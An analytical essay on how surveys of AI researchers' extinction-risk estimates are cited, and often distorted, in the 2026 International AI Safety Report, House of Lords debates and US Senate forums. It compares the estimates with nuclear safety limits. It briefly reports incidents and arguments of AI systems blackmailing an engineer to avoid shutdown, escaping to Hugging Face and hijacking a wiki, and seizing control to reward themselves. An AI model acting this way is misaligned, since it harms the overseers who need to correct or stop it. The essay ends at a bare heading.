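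Two shorter updates came out between the full reports. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, was published in October and covers capabilities and risks. It contains no survey of what AI researchers expect, but it does include a survey of software developers, with a chart that lists 26,004 respondents. In that survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily and 47% somewhat or highly mistrusted them. The second update, also by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed in November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

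### Two surveys and no figures

The 2026 report cites the Expert Survey in its section on loss of control, which states that "Experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity of loss of control scenarios". The report supports this sentence with a 2025 survey by S. Field, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?*, and the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues on the 2023 Expert Survey. The journal version of the preprint had appeared in October 2025, before the report's cutoff for new evidence. The sentence gives no result, sample size, date or response rate, and readers have to look up the references to learn that the evidence comes from surveys.

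The Expert Survey is good evidence for the sentence's claim that researchers disagree about likelihood. Respondents to its question about control split almost evenly between those who gave at least a 10% chance and those who gave less. The survey is weaker evidence that they disagree about severity, because the question asked only about an extinction-level outcome.

For the same reason, the report would have been wrong to present the survey's median of 10% as the chance of losing control. The report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. That could happen without a catastrophe. The interim report noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. A researcher might put the chance of losing control at 40% and the chance of extinction as a result at 2%.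 The survey recorded only the second kind of estimate, which can never be higher than the first. The report does not explain why it left the figure out, but this difference would have been a good reason to print it only with the original question.

The report then cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, and four for the view that they are implausible. These numbers don't measure how many experts hold each view. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote one of the six, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote another. Hinton and Russell are senior advisers to the report. One of the four, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, is a review of arguments, not a poll. Another is a philosophical analysis of popular arguments against existential risk. Both are useful guides to the sceptical case, but their titles don't show that their authors are sceptics.

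The list of contributors is more balanced than this might suggest. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. They wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which the report cites for the view that organisations and regulators will take years to adapt to AI, regardless of what it can do.

### Forecasts with numbers

The 2026 report does include expert forecasts, but on other subjects. In the foreword, Bengio says the team drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

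| Forecast | Who made it | Result printed | Number of people given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test | "Experts" in a Forecasting Research Institute study | 50% chance of reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | No |
| Share of US electricity used for AI by the end of 2030 | "Experts" in a survey by the same institute | 7.4% in the median scenario | No |
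| Six years of AI progress (2018–2024) compressed into two | AI forecasting experts | Median of 20% | No |
| The same | Superforecasters, people skilled at general forecasting | Median of 8% | No |

The last two rows come from a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The writers handle it fairly well. They call it a pilot study, describe the event, and report the two groups separately, so readers can see that the specialists thought rapid acceleration more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. They add that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They presumably mean the superforecasters, since 18% would be a decrease from the specialists' 20%, but they don't say so.

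The omission of sample sizes matters more for the institute's forecasts. The participants are identified only as "experts", who could be AI researchers, economists or others. But anyone can check these forecasts against the outcomes once their deadlines pass.

The International AI Safety Report uses four OECD scenarios to describe how far AI will have come by 2030. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and in the last scenario AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report calls all four plausible, attaches no probabilities, and reports "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. This chapter does not cite the Expert Survey, which first appears much later, as number 702 in a reference list ordered by first use.

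Its 2023 forecasts imply roughly a 16% chance of HLMI by 2030. HLMI is a harder milestone than the OECD's fourth scenario because it includes physical work, at which the machines in that scenario still largely lag behind people. The forecasts were also more than two years old by February 2026. These were reasons to leave the forecasts out, but the report presents four scenarios without indicating whether experts consider the fourth a remote possibility or close to an even bet.

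One claim about a majority, that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", appears in the introduction without a reference, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

### What climate scientists mean by "likely"

IPCC reports use two vocabularies for uncertainty. The first expresses probability, with "likely" meaning a 66–100% chance. The second expresses confidence, based on the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. The reports need both because confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. Someone who has examined a coin, for example, can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is only 50%.

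The 2026 executive summary says that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In the IPCC's technical usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The 2026 summary gives no range for the word, and neither did the 2024 report when it said that some experts thought loss of control "likely". A reader could take "likely" to mean anything from a serious possibility to a near certainty.

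The October 2025 update gives a numerical range for one probability phrase, in a prediction by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective. The range matches the top band of the probability yardstick that the Government Office for Science printed in 2023. But the yardstick measures how probable an event is, while the update calls the range "confidence", which IPCC authors have to keep separate from probability.

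Because the evidence on loss of control is limited and agreement is low, an IPCC author would probably report low confidence and give no probability. The 2026 report comes close to this when it describes "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The IPCC's scheme would add separate grades for the evidence and the agreement, which a phrase like "experts disagree" mixes together. Experts might all share a belief that rests on very little evidence, or remain divided after years of good studies.

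IPCC terms such as "likely" also differ from a survey median in that they express the report writers' judgement after weighing the evidence, while the median summarises the answers of people who may have thought about the question for a minute. The writers' judgement should usually carry more weight on the probability of a disaster. But a survey is direct evidence of whether experts disagree. The 2026 writers therefore cited the Expert Survey for the kind of claim it supports best, and could have made that claim with high confidence.

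### What "some" and "others" leave out

Describing disagreement in words makes it harder to misreport. Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that a survey had found a majority when it had not, but nobody can turn "some experts consider such scenarios implausible" into a majority. This approach also avoids making guesses look like measurements, and it leaves room to explain why experts disagree. The International AI Safety Report 2026 traces the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it.

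A median does not show the reasons behind researchers' answers. Two researchers might both answer 1%, one because she doubts that AI will ever be capable enough to escape control, the other because he expects governments to keep it away from power grids and banks. Such restrictions are unnecessary if she is right, but they are the reason the risk is low if he is. A government that saw only the two answers would not know whether they supported restrictions.

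But "some" and "others" would be accurate whether experts were split evenly or 95% of them were on one side. This matters most to readers who cannot judge the arguments themselves and want to know how many specialists hold each view. They may assume an even split, as readers of the House of Lords Library's briefing might have.

The two-sided description also does not clearly fit researchers with intermediate views, such as one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median answer to several of the Expert Survey's questions. Some people would call a 5% risk of extinction implausible, and others would say it obviously merits attention, so the 2026 report could describe experts as disagreeing even if they gave the same number.

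## Why do caveats survive in some documents and vanish in others?

The table lists seven claims about AI researchers' expectations that officials, scientists or peers took from a survey. Only one, in the UK DSIT discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, came with numbers of respondents and response rates.

| Document | Date | Figure | Survey | Question's wording | Number of answers | Response rate | Survey's date |
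|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report (NSTC) | October 2016 | Half saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 | Müller and Bostrom | Partly | No | No | Year of publication |
| Lord St John, House of Lords | July 2023 | 50% gave a "10% or greater" chance of extinction | 2022 Expert Survey, not named | Mostly | No | No | No |
| UK government, discussion paper, footnote 100 | October 2023 | Over 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035 | 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys; Zhang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Years of publication |
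| Same paper, footnote 102 | October 2023 | "Many, if not most" don't expect it within twenty years | Michael and colleagues | No | No | No | Year of publication |
| UK government, Annex A | October 2023 | 50% chance by 2040–2068 | Several, not named beside the figure | No | No | No | Range of years |
| Lord Strasburger, House of Lords | January 2026 | "A majority" gave at least 10% | 2022 Expert Survey, not named | No | No | No | Yes |
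| International AI Safety Report 2026 | February 2026 | None ("Experts disagree") | 2023 Expert Survey; Field | No | No | No | Years of publication |

Six of the seven claims included a date of some kind, probably because almost any reference includes a year and a year takes little space. Both speeches omitted the number of answers and the response rate, but so did four of the five written claims, so putting a claim in writing doesn't ensure that its caveats survive. DSIT's best-documented and worst-documented claims are a few lines apart on the same page.

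Seven documents are far too few for meaningful percentages. They are all prominent, and both speeches come from the same chamber of one parliament. The table also omits the worst cases, in which the speaker gave so little detail that nobody can tell whether the figure came from a survey. Lord Markham's "10% or so" and the 5% in Lord Fairfax's question about the aeroplane are both missing for this reason. The table therefore probably makes citation practice look better than it generally is.

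### Room for a footnote

A footnote let DSIT's writers report response rates without interrupting the argument. They also had eight outside reviewers with different views on AI, and one of them may have asked for the note, though this is a guess.

Review cannot be the whole explanation. The same eight people had the chance to comment on footnote 102, which has no numbers. More than 50 experts contributed to Annex A, which has plenty of notes but none giving the source of its range of dates. A better explanation may be that writers document the claims they expect someone to attack. In October 2023, readers were likely to challenge a government paper that mentioned human-level machines by 2035. They were much less likely to challenge a sentence saying that most researchers were not worried, and hardly anybody would dispute that "experts disagree".

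A speaker in a debate has little time for caveats and no footnotes to put them in. During the Lords debate of January 2026, the government whip Baroness Blake interrupted a speech to remind peers of the four-minute advisory limit, because the previous debate had run short of time, according to Hansard. Lord Strasburger, who spoke next, covered surveillance, nuclear war, hacking, engineered diseases and self-improving machines, and gave the survey one sentence. Lord Tarassenko, who followed him, said it would take "a superhuman effort" to speak intelligently on the subject in the time.

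The time limit is a good excuse for leaving out a response rate, but a poor one for the word "majority". Lord Strasburger's sentence has 31 words. He could have said in 30, "In a 2022 survey, 48% of 559 AI researchers gave machines that outperform all workers at least a 10% chance of an 'extremely bad' long-run effect, such as human extinction." This version includes the number of answers and most of the question. It would have taken no longer to say, although he would have needed the right figures in front of him.

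### Figures that arrive second-hand

Few of the people who quote these surveys in a debate are likely to have read them. Lord St John got his figure from a podcast. Others may rely on press reports, which had already changed the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although 5% was only the median estimate.

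Press coverage can weaken one part of a survey result while strengthening another. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists in the 2023 Expert Survey "give a non-zero possibility of human extinction", when the survey's figure was for at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The article weakened the claim by dropping the 5% threshold and strengthened it by replacing "extremely bad" with "human extinction". A legislator who relied on the article would need to read the paper to correct either change.

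Campaign groups are another possible source. Lord Hunt opened the January 2026 debate by thanking ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for "the support it is giving me". Baroness Foster thanked it too, and Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed its campaign. But neither Lord Hunt nor Baroness Foster quoted a survey figure. Lord Strasburger quoted one without thanking the group, and nothing in the debate shows where he got his "majority". A campaign group has reason to use striking numbers, though it also has some reason to avoid being caught using a wrong one.

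Legislators normally rely on intermediaries for evidence. *Evidence-based policymaking in the legislatures* (*Policy & Politics*, 2023), which draws on 39 interviews with legislators, party employees and civil servants in the Finnish parliament, reports that political parties there collect, process and pass on much of the evidence. *Improving the use of evidence in legislatures* (Rose, Kenny and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews and surveys of 157 people and observation of four committees in the UK Parliament, advises universities to work through "trusted knowledge brokers". That is sensible advice for getting research noticed, but a legislator who trusts the sender has less reason to ask how many people answered a survey.

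### From "half" to "a majority", and from respondents to experts

Some of the distortion happens without an intermediary. "The median was 10%" is hard to say aloud to people who may not remember what a median is, so a helpful speaker turns it into "at least half of them gave 10% or more". "At least half" then becomes "most", and "most" becomes "a majority". Each version sounds like a paraphrase of the one before. The last change matters more in a parliament than elsewhere, because parliaments settle questions by majority.

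The same median also means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or less. That wording is just as accurate and brief, but it sounds quite different, and nobody in the Lords used it.

The description of the respondents changes in a similar way. "The AI researchers who answered" is naturally shortened to "AI researchers", which sounds like the whole field. "Experts" is broader still, and it includes people who chose not to answer. The figures leave out two such experts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that she was invited and did not respond.

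### How often do scientists misquote each other?

Legislators are not unusually careless with sources. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have checked samples of journal articles against the sources they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these studies, covering 32,074 quotations. A "quotation" here is any claim that an author supports with a reference, even if it doesn't use the source's words.

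| Kind of error | What it means | Share of quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | The source does not fully support the claim | 16.9% |
| Major | The claim seriously misrepresents the source, for example by citing it on a disease it never mentions | 8.0% |
| Minor | A factual slip, such as "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients | 7.8% |
| Second-hand | The author cites a work that itself cites the original | 5.3% |

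The rows don't add up because fewer studies reported the separate kinds. Results also varied so much that a similar study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%, so the headline figure supports nothing more precise than "about one in six".

The quotation error rate has not improved in forty years. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a higher rate, 25.4% across 28 studies, but some of the older studies counted references instead of quotations, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. In 2025 Jergas and Baethge estimated the missing quotation counts, using an average of 1.56 quotations per reference, which lowered the rate for the original 28 studies to 17.0%.

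Baethge and Jergas think that many of the errors are innocent. Authors work under time pressure, misread a source, or revise a paragraph and forget to move the reference. They advise authors to read the paper they quote and not to rely on reviews or abstracts. In the earlier analysis, however, indirect references accounted for less than a sixth of all quotation problems, which is a reason to doubt that podcasts and briefings cause all such errors.

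The studies mostly checked peer-reviewed research articles, although one of the 46 looked at mental health policy documents. Researchers can open the source as they write, and they have editors and referees. If they still get one quotation in six wrong, a speaker at a hearing who has four minutes and is relying on memory is unlikely to do better. But this is an inference, since the studies didn't cover speeches.

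The medical checkers asked only whether the source supported the claim, so they would not count a missing response rate as an error. They would probably class DSIT's figure of 406 respondents, for a survey that 352 people answered, as a minor error. Lord Strasburger's "majority" for 48% might also be minor, since it is only a few points out, though it changes the political meaning of his sentence. At the medical rate of 16.9%, we would expect about one of the seven quotations in the table to be faulty, but a strict checker would find fault with at least five. This comparison is unfair to the speakers and officials, because their sentences have been scrutinised much more closely than a routine reference in a medical journal.

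### To decide, to inform or to justify

Studies of quotation accuracy assume that an author wants to report a source correctly. Policy researchers ask what the person citing a source wanted it for. The American sociologist Carol Weiss did much of the early work, and her paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguished seven ways of thinking about the use of research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out a shorter version of her scheme. Instrumental use applies research directly to a decision. Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem. Tactical use covers strategic and symbolic moves, such as citing a study to back a position already taken.

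People who cite a survey need different amounts of detail depending on their purpose. An official setting a budget from a survey would need the response rate, because a biased sample could make the budget wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether researchers are worried can manage with a rough figure. A speaker defending a settled position needs a number that supports it, and caveats make that number less useful.

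Researchers have repeatedly found that legislatures use research tactically. In *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (Weiss, 1989), committee staff in the US Congress described using analysis mainly for political advantage, although they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. They valued information more when they knew its source and understood the source's political motives. *Use of research evidence in legislatures* (Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies, most of them American, and found symbolic or tactical use more often than any other kind. Most of the studies observed such use, but this doesn't show that most uses are symbolic or tactical.

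A later study, *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023), did count how often congressional offices used science for different purposes. The researchers interviewed 58 staff members who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows. They asked about the main issues each person worked on and whether the office already had a position. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, staff used science to support an existing position in 73% of cases and to develop a new one in 19%. For the fellows, the figures were 68% and 18%. Similar research on committees in the 1980s had found that about 17% of uses were to develop new positions.

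People with advanced scientific training showed almost the same pattern as everyone else, so better training would probably not change what Congress uses science for. It might still change how well people quote it, or how well they explain a median to a senator. Close to 60% of the staff said they struggled to convey scientific information to outsiders, and fellows reported fewer difficulties overall. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) note in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that staff act as science communicators but rarely get training in it.

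Applying these findings to AI requires some care. The staff worked on some of the most polarised subjects in Congress, which may have raised the share of tactical use, and both groups were describing their own behaviour. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* gives a milder picture. It draws on a study that followed US federal policymakers over time, and whose findings favour conceptual use over direct, instrumental use. Tactical use also does not imply misquotation, since an office can cite a survey accurately to support a position it already held.

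Caveats may vanish more because of what legislators want from research than because anyone wishes to mislead. *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures* (Ouimet, 2023) lists features that help or hinder the use of research. Short, clear formats and links to stories and anecdotes help, while contradictory findings and the perception that research "comes with too much uncertainty" are obstacles. If so, a briefing with one median is more likely to reach the floor than one with four medians and a response rate. Honest speakers could then still quote mostly figures without caveats, because those are the figures that reach them.

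### Or do speakers pick the figure that suits them?

A less charitable explanation is that people choose the number that helps their case and drop whatever weakens it. There is evidence of this in other fields. According to The Journalist's Resource, a study in *Science* of American policy documents from 1995 to 2021 found very little overlap between the research that Democratic and Republican committees cite, and the same division between left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks. Studies of quotation accuracy would not detect this, because every citation could be correct.

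The seven claims show no single pattern. Lord Strasburger's mistake helped his argument for a moratorium, but Lord St John quoted an alarming figure fairly accurately and then disagreed with it. DSIT attached caveats to the claim that might frighten people but not to the reassuring one, which looks more like institutional caution than alarmism. The clearest sign of selection is that the White House and both British papers took dates from the surveys but no risk figures. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, because a risk figure is as short as a date.

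With more citations, a researcher could test the two explanations against each other. If speakers are compressing honestly, their errors should hurt their case about as often as they help it. In that case, at least 15 of 20 misquotations would favour the speaker only about 2% of the time. The test could mislead if several speakers copied one mistake from the same briefing, because their errors would not be independent. People also misremember in the direction of what they already believe, which would skew the result without any dishonesty.

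A second test would look at which survey people choose. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a University College London team's survey of over 4,000 AI researchers about what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that the existential threat was not researchers' main concern. This is compatible with the Expert Survey, since a person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something more immediate. A speaker could cite the London survey to calm the House or the Expert Survey to alarm it. If speakers nearly always chose the survey that matched their side, compression could not explain the pattern. A speaker who cited both would be good evidence against the cynical view.

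Researchers have most of the material they need for such work. Ouimet and colleagues note that few studies analyse the content of parliamentary debates, although this would show how legislators use research. In *Partisan Knowledge Claims in Congressional Oversight*, Lowande and Mark Weiss used a language model to extract findings and predictions from congressional committee reports going back to the 103rd Congress, which began in 1993. The same method could extract every claim about what "experts" or "researchers" think, and people could then check those claims against the surveys.

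Speakers' notes and the briefings they received would reveal even more. If Lord Strasburger's notes already contained "a majority", he repeated someone else's error in good faith. If they gave the figure as 48%, he changed it when he spoke, and he would be the person to ask why.

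## How much of the policy argument rested on the figures?

Very little of the policy argument rested on the survey figures. In the main cases since 2023, the conclusion nearly always still follows if the figure is removed. Officials and legislators who wanted action on AI relied more on famous scientists, company heads, the head of a security service and, by 2026, things that AI systems had done.

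### Deleting the figure

The table sorts the cases by the survey's role in the argument. A figure counts as an illustration if the speaker could have dropped it without weakening the argument.

| Case | Role of the survey | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax's aeroplane question, July 2023 | Sole support, if his 5% came from a survey | A comparison with nothing to compare |
| Lord St John, July 2023 | Illustration | His whole argument, since he disagreed with the figure |
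| British discussion paper for the 2023 summit, on human-level AI by 2035 | One support among several | Companies' aims and forecasts from computing trends |
| Four statements to the Senate forum, December 2023 | No figure used | Everything |
| Lord Strasburger on a moratorium, January 2026 | One support among several | A second range of figures and the warnings of company heads |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No figure used, though it cites two surveys | Ten works for and against |

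The UK government discussion paper sets out the case for the Bletchley Park summit. It cites surveys that gave human-level AI a greater than 10% chance by 2035, then reports that forecasts based on computing costs and research spending sometimes reach the same probability for the same year. The paper could therefore have given the same figure without the surveys. It also concludes that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood", and supports this with problems that need no survey, such as developers' inability to explain how their models work, missing safety standards, and competition that discourages companies from spending on safety. This reasoning is sound for research, which is cheap, but would be much weaker as a case for halting development.

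The paper's reassuring claim, that "many, if not most" researchers were unconcerned, leaned harder on a survey, but no recommendation depended on it.

The Senate forum of 6 December 2023 was about "doomsday scenarios", and fifteen outside participants submitted statements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, justified the forum by citing that year's open letter calling for a pause and "a great deal of public concern" (Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). A survey median would have been relevant, but two worried participants and two sceptical ones made their arguments without citing one.

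Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He told senators that if developers build such AI before they can reliably give it the goals they intend, the most likely outcome is human extinction. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) supported this claim with Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and with how little anyone understands about how current systems work. Citing the 2022 Expert Survey would have weakened his case because its medians were 5% and 10%, although its respondents did not have to assume that developers still couldn't reliably give AI the goals they intend.

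Yoshua Bengio came closest to citing a poll. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) reports that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, himself included, place AGI between a few years and a few decades away. The sample is only three people, though it includes the sceptic Yann LeCun. Bengio argued that the consequences could be so drastic that decision-makers should reduce the risk while its likelihood is still uncertain, an argument that does not depend on a date or a probability.

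Among the sceptics, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, cited a survey of experts on risk scenarios in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023), but quoted only a sentence saying it had become unclear which scenarios experts find most plausible. Her main comparison was with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng rejected polling outright. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) argued that people overestimate the chance of a rare disaster once someone asks them about it, so senators needed something better than "taking the average of people's opinions".

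Only Lord Strasburger cited a survey of researchers in the January 2026 Lords debate on a moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. The survey's 10% and the second estimate he gave, 5% to 20%, are both above that level, so he could have made his argument without the survey, but he needed at least one of the two estimates to compare with the 1%.

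Lord Hunt, who opened that debate, gave no probability. He cited the AI Security Institute's warning that, in a worst case, people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. He also cited the arms treaties that rival powers signed during and after the Cold War, and the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. The Warnock example supports setting rules before a technology arrives, whatever the odds that it goes wrong.

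Correcting Lord Strasburger's "majority" to 48% would probably have changed nobody's mind, because the peers who doubted a moratorium did not claim the risk was low. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable, Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work, and Lord Markham feared that North Korea would carry on anyway. They disagreed with Lord Hunt about whether other countries would comply, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

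Without the two surveys, the 2026 international report would still cite works for and against the view that extreme outcomes are plausible. Readers would still see the disagreement, but they would have no cited source that measures how common each view is.

### Signatures, witnesses and incidents

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* came up more often in these debates than any survey. According to the center, it was meant to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously, and it did this well. But it only ranks the risk as a priority, so researchers who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and at 50% could both sign it in good conscience, whereas a survey would record the difference between their estimates.

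Unlike a survey median, testimony can include reasons. Bengio's statement to the forum describes three ways an AI could end up with harmful goals. Someone might deliberately tell it to preserve itself, its developers might fail to instil the limits they intended, or a system trained with rewards might take control from its operators to reward itself. An opponent can challenge each of these arguments, and if one is wrong, the number of people who believed it doesn't matter. But few legislators can judge such arguments, so they may rely on the witness's prizes instead. Prizes can't settle the disagreement, because LeCun, who disputes the risk, shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

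Company heads have tended to supply the numbers. In the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax quoted the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). Even the low end is twice the median answer to most of the Expert Survey's risk questions. Amodei sees unreleased models that most researchers do not, which is a reason to listen to him. He also sells AI, and it's hard to say whether that raises or lowers his estimate, since a frightening figure might make his product seem powerful or invite regulation of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes such estimates, known as "p(doom)", as best guesses, with no scientific way to determine the odds. The same is true of survey answers, though everyone in a survey group at least answers the same question.

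Legislators can also drop the qualification from an executive's estimate. On 8 January, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying that people understand "maybe" 3% of how AI systems work, according to Parallel Parliament. Three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones told the House that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%".

Lord Fairfax based his January question on a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. An intelligence chief assesses threats for a living, has secret information and does not sell AI, so his concern carries a different kind of authority from a researcher's. But the public cannot inspect his evidence, and the words Lord Fairfax quoted include no probability. In the written question, McCallum warns of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI that may evade human control. When Lord Fairfax repeated the warning in his speech, he left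 out the words "potential future", which made a possible future danger sound like a present one.

By 2026, legislators could also point to events. Baroness Foster told the Lords that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model for a cyberattack in which the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks by itself. Lord Goldsmith described an experiment in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the researcher Cotra. Cotra had investigated how OpenAI's models broke out and reached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that the models then hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that nobody from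 the largest AI companies was due to speak at the briefing.

An incident gives better evidence than any opinion does that a particular kind of failure can happen. It is much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because a hijacked wiki is many steps away from extinction, and those steps are what people disagree about. Speakers also cite incidents for more than they show, as they do with surveys. The cyberattack was a case of people misusing AI, but Baroness Foster cited it in a debate about superintelligence. The Bishop of Hereford attributed the blackmail to "early experimental examples of super AI", although the system was not one.

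### The same risk over the same hundred years

If the policy argument depended so little on the figures, a reader might wonder whether it matters if the true number is 5% or 0.5%. Some estimates are far lower than 5%. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI experts who answered the same question gave a median of 3%, and a small group of specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%.

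The figures can be judged against safety requirements, such as the three successive limits on major nuclear core accidents that Stuart Russell described to senators in 2023.

The estimates and the limits cover different periods, so they need converting. Suppose the risk is the same every year. If *P* is the probability over *T* years, the probability over 100 years is

*P*₁₀₀ = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(100/*T*)

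The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Over 100 years, it becomes 1 − 0.9962^(100/78), or about 0.49%. The 2023 question to researchers already had a 100-year deadline, so it needs no conversion.

| Estimate or requirement | As stated | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, extinction-level outcome | 5% within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022, extinction | 3% by 2100 | 3.8% |
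| First nuclear requirement, major core accident | Once in 10,000 years | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022, extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.49% |
| Second nuclear requirement | Once in a million years | 0.01% |
| Third nuclear requirement | Once in 10 million years | 0.001% |
| Ng's example, extinction by a rogue AI | 1 in 10 million over 100 years | 0.00001% |

The researchers' median is five times the limit set by the first nuclear requirement, while the superforecasters' median is about half that limit. The two medians are about 500 and 50 times the limit set by the second requirement. Both limits are also for an accident that humanity would survive, and a limit for extinction should presumably be stricter. On these numbers, readers should conclude that AI would fail a modern safety standard whether they trust the researchers or the superforecasters.

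The wording of the questions explains only part of the gap between the two groups. The researchers' question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, which should raise their answers. But the AI experts in the 2022 study considered only extinction, as the superforecasters did, and their median was still about eight times higher. That ratio is uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two medians overlap slightly (0.49% to 10% for the experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters).

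The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time also matters. If AI causes a catastrophe, it may well do so in the years around the arrival of much more capable systems. If the superforecasters' whole 0.38% fell within one decade, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,600, well above the first nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000. Whether their estimate meets the loosest standard therefore depends on how the risk is distributed over time.

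This conversion also shows a gap in Lord Strasburger's comparison. He said a 1% risk would be unthinkable in the nuclear industry but gave no period, and a percentage without a period cannot be compared with a failure rate. The first requirement Russell described would permit a risk of almost exactly 1% in a century, although the later requirements do support Lord Strasburger. Lord Fairfax's aeroplane comparison has the same problem, because its 5% is the risk of one flight, whereas the researchers were thinking of a century or of all future time.

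### What a pause would have to be worth

The exact estimate of extinction risk starts to matter when a policy also does harm. In an invented example with a world of 8 billion people, a testing rule delays useful medicines a little, which causes 100,000 deaths, and removes one hundredth of the extinction risk. A long pause delays them more, which causes 10 million deaths, and removes a tenth of the risk.

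| Chance of extinction in 100 years | Expected lives saved by the testing rule (cost: 100,000) | Expected lives saved by the pause (cost: 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (researchers) | 4 million | 40 million |
| 0.49% (superforecasters) | about 390,000 | about 3.9 million |
| 0.00001% (Ng's example) | 8 | 80 |

The testing rule is worth having whether the risk is set at the researchers' median or the superforecasters'. The pause is worth having only if the risk is above 1.25%, and the researchers' median is above that threshold while the superforecasters' is below it. A legislator could therefore ignore the dispute over the number when deciding on the testing rule, but not when deciding on the pause.

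The calculations treat disempowerment as equivalent to death and include only people alive today. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would accept the pause at a much lower risk, perhaps even at the superforecasters' figure, so two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about the pause. If the pause removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, it would not be justified at either median. None of the surveys included a question about how much any policy would reduce the risk, although the case for a moratorium depends on that as much as on the risk itself.

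### Can a guess be compared with a failure rate?

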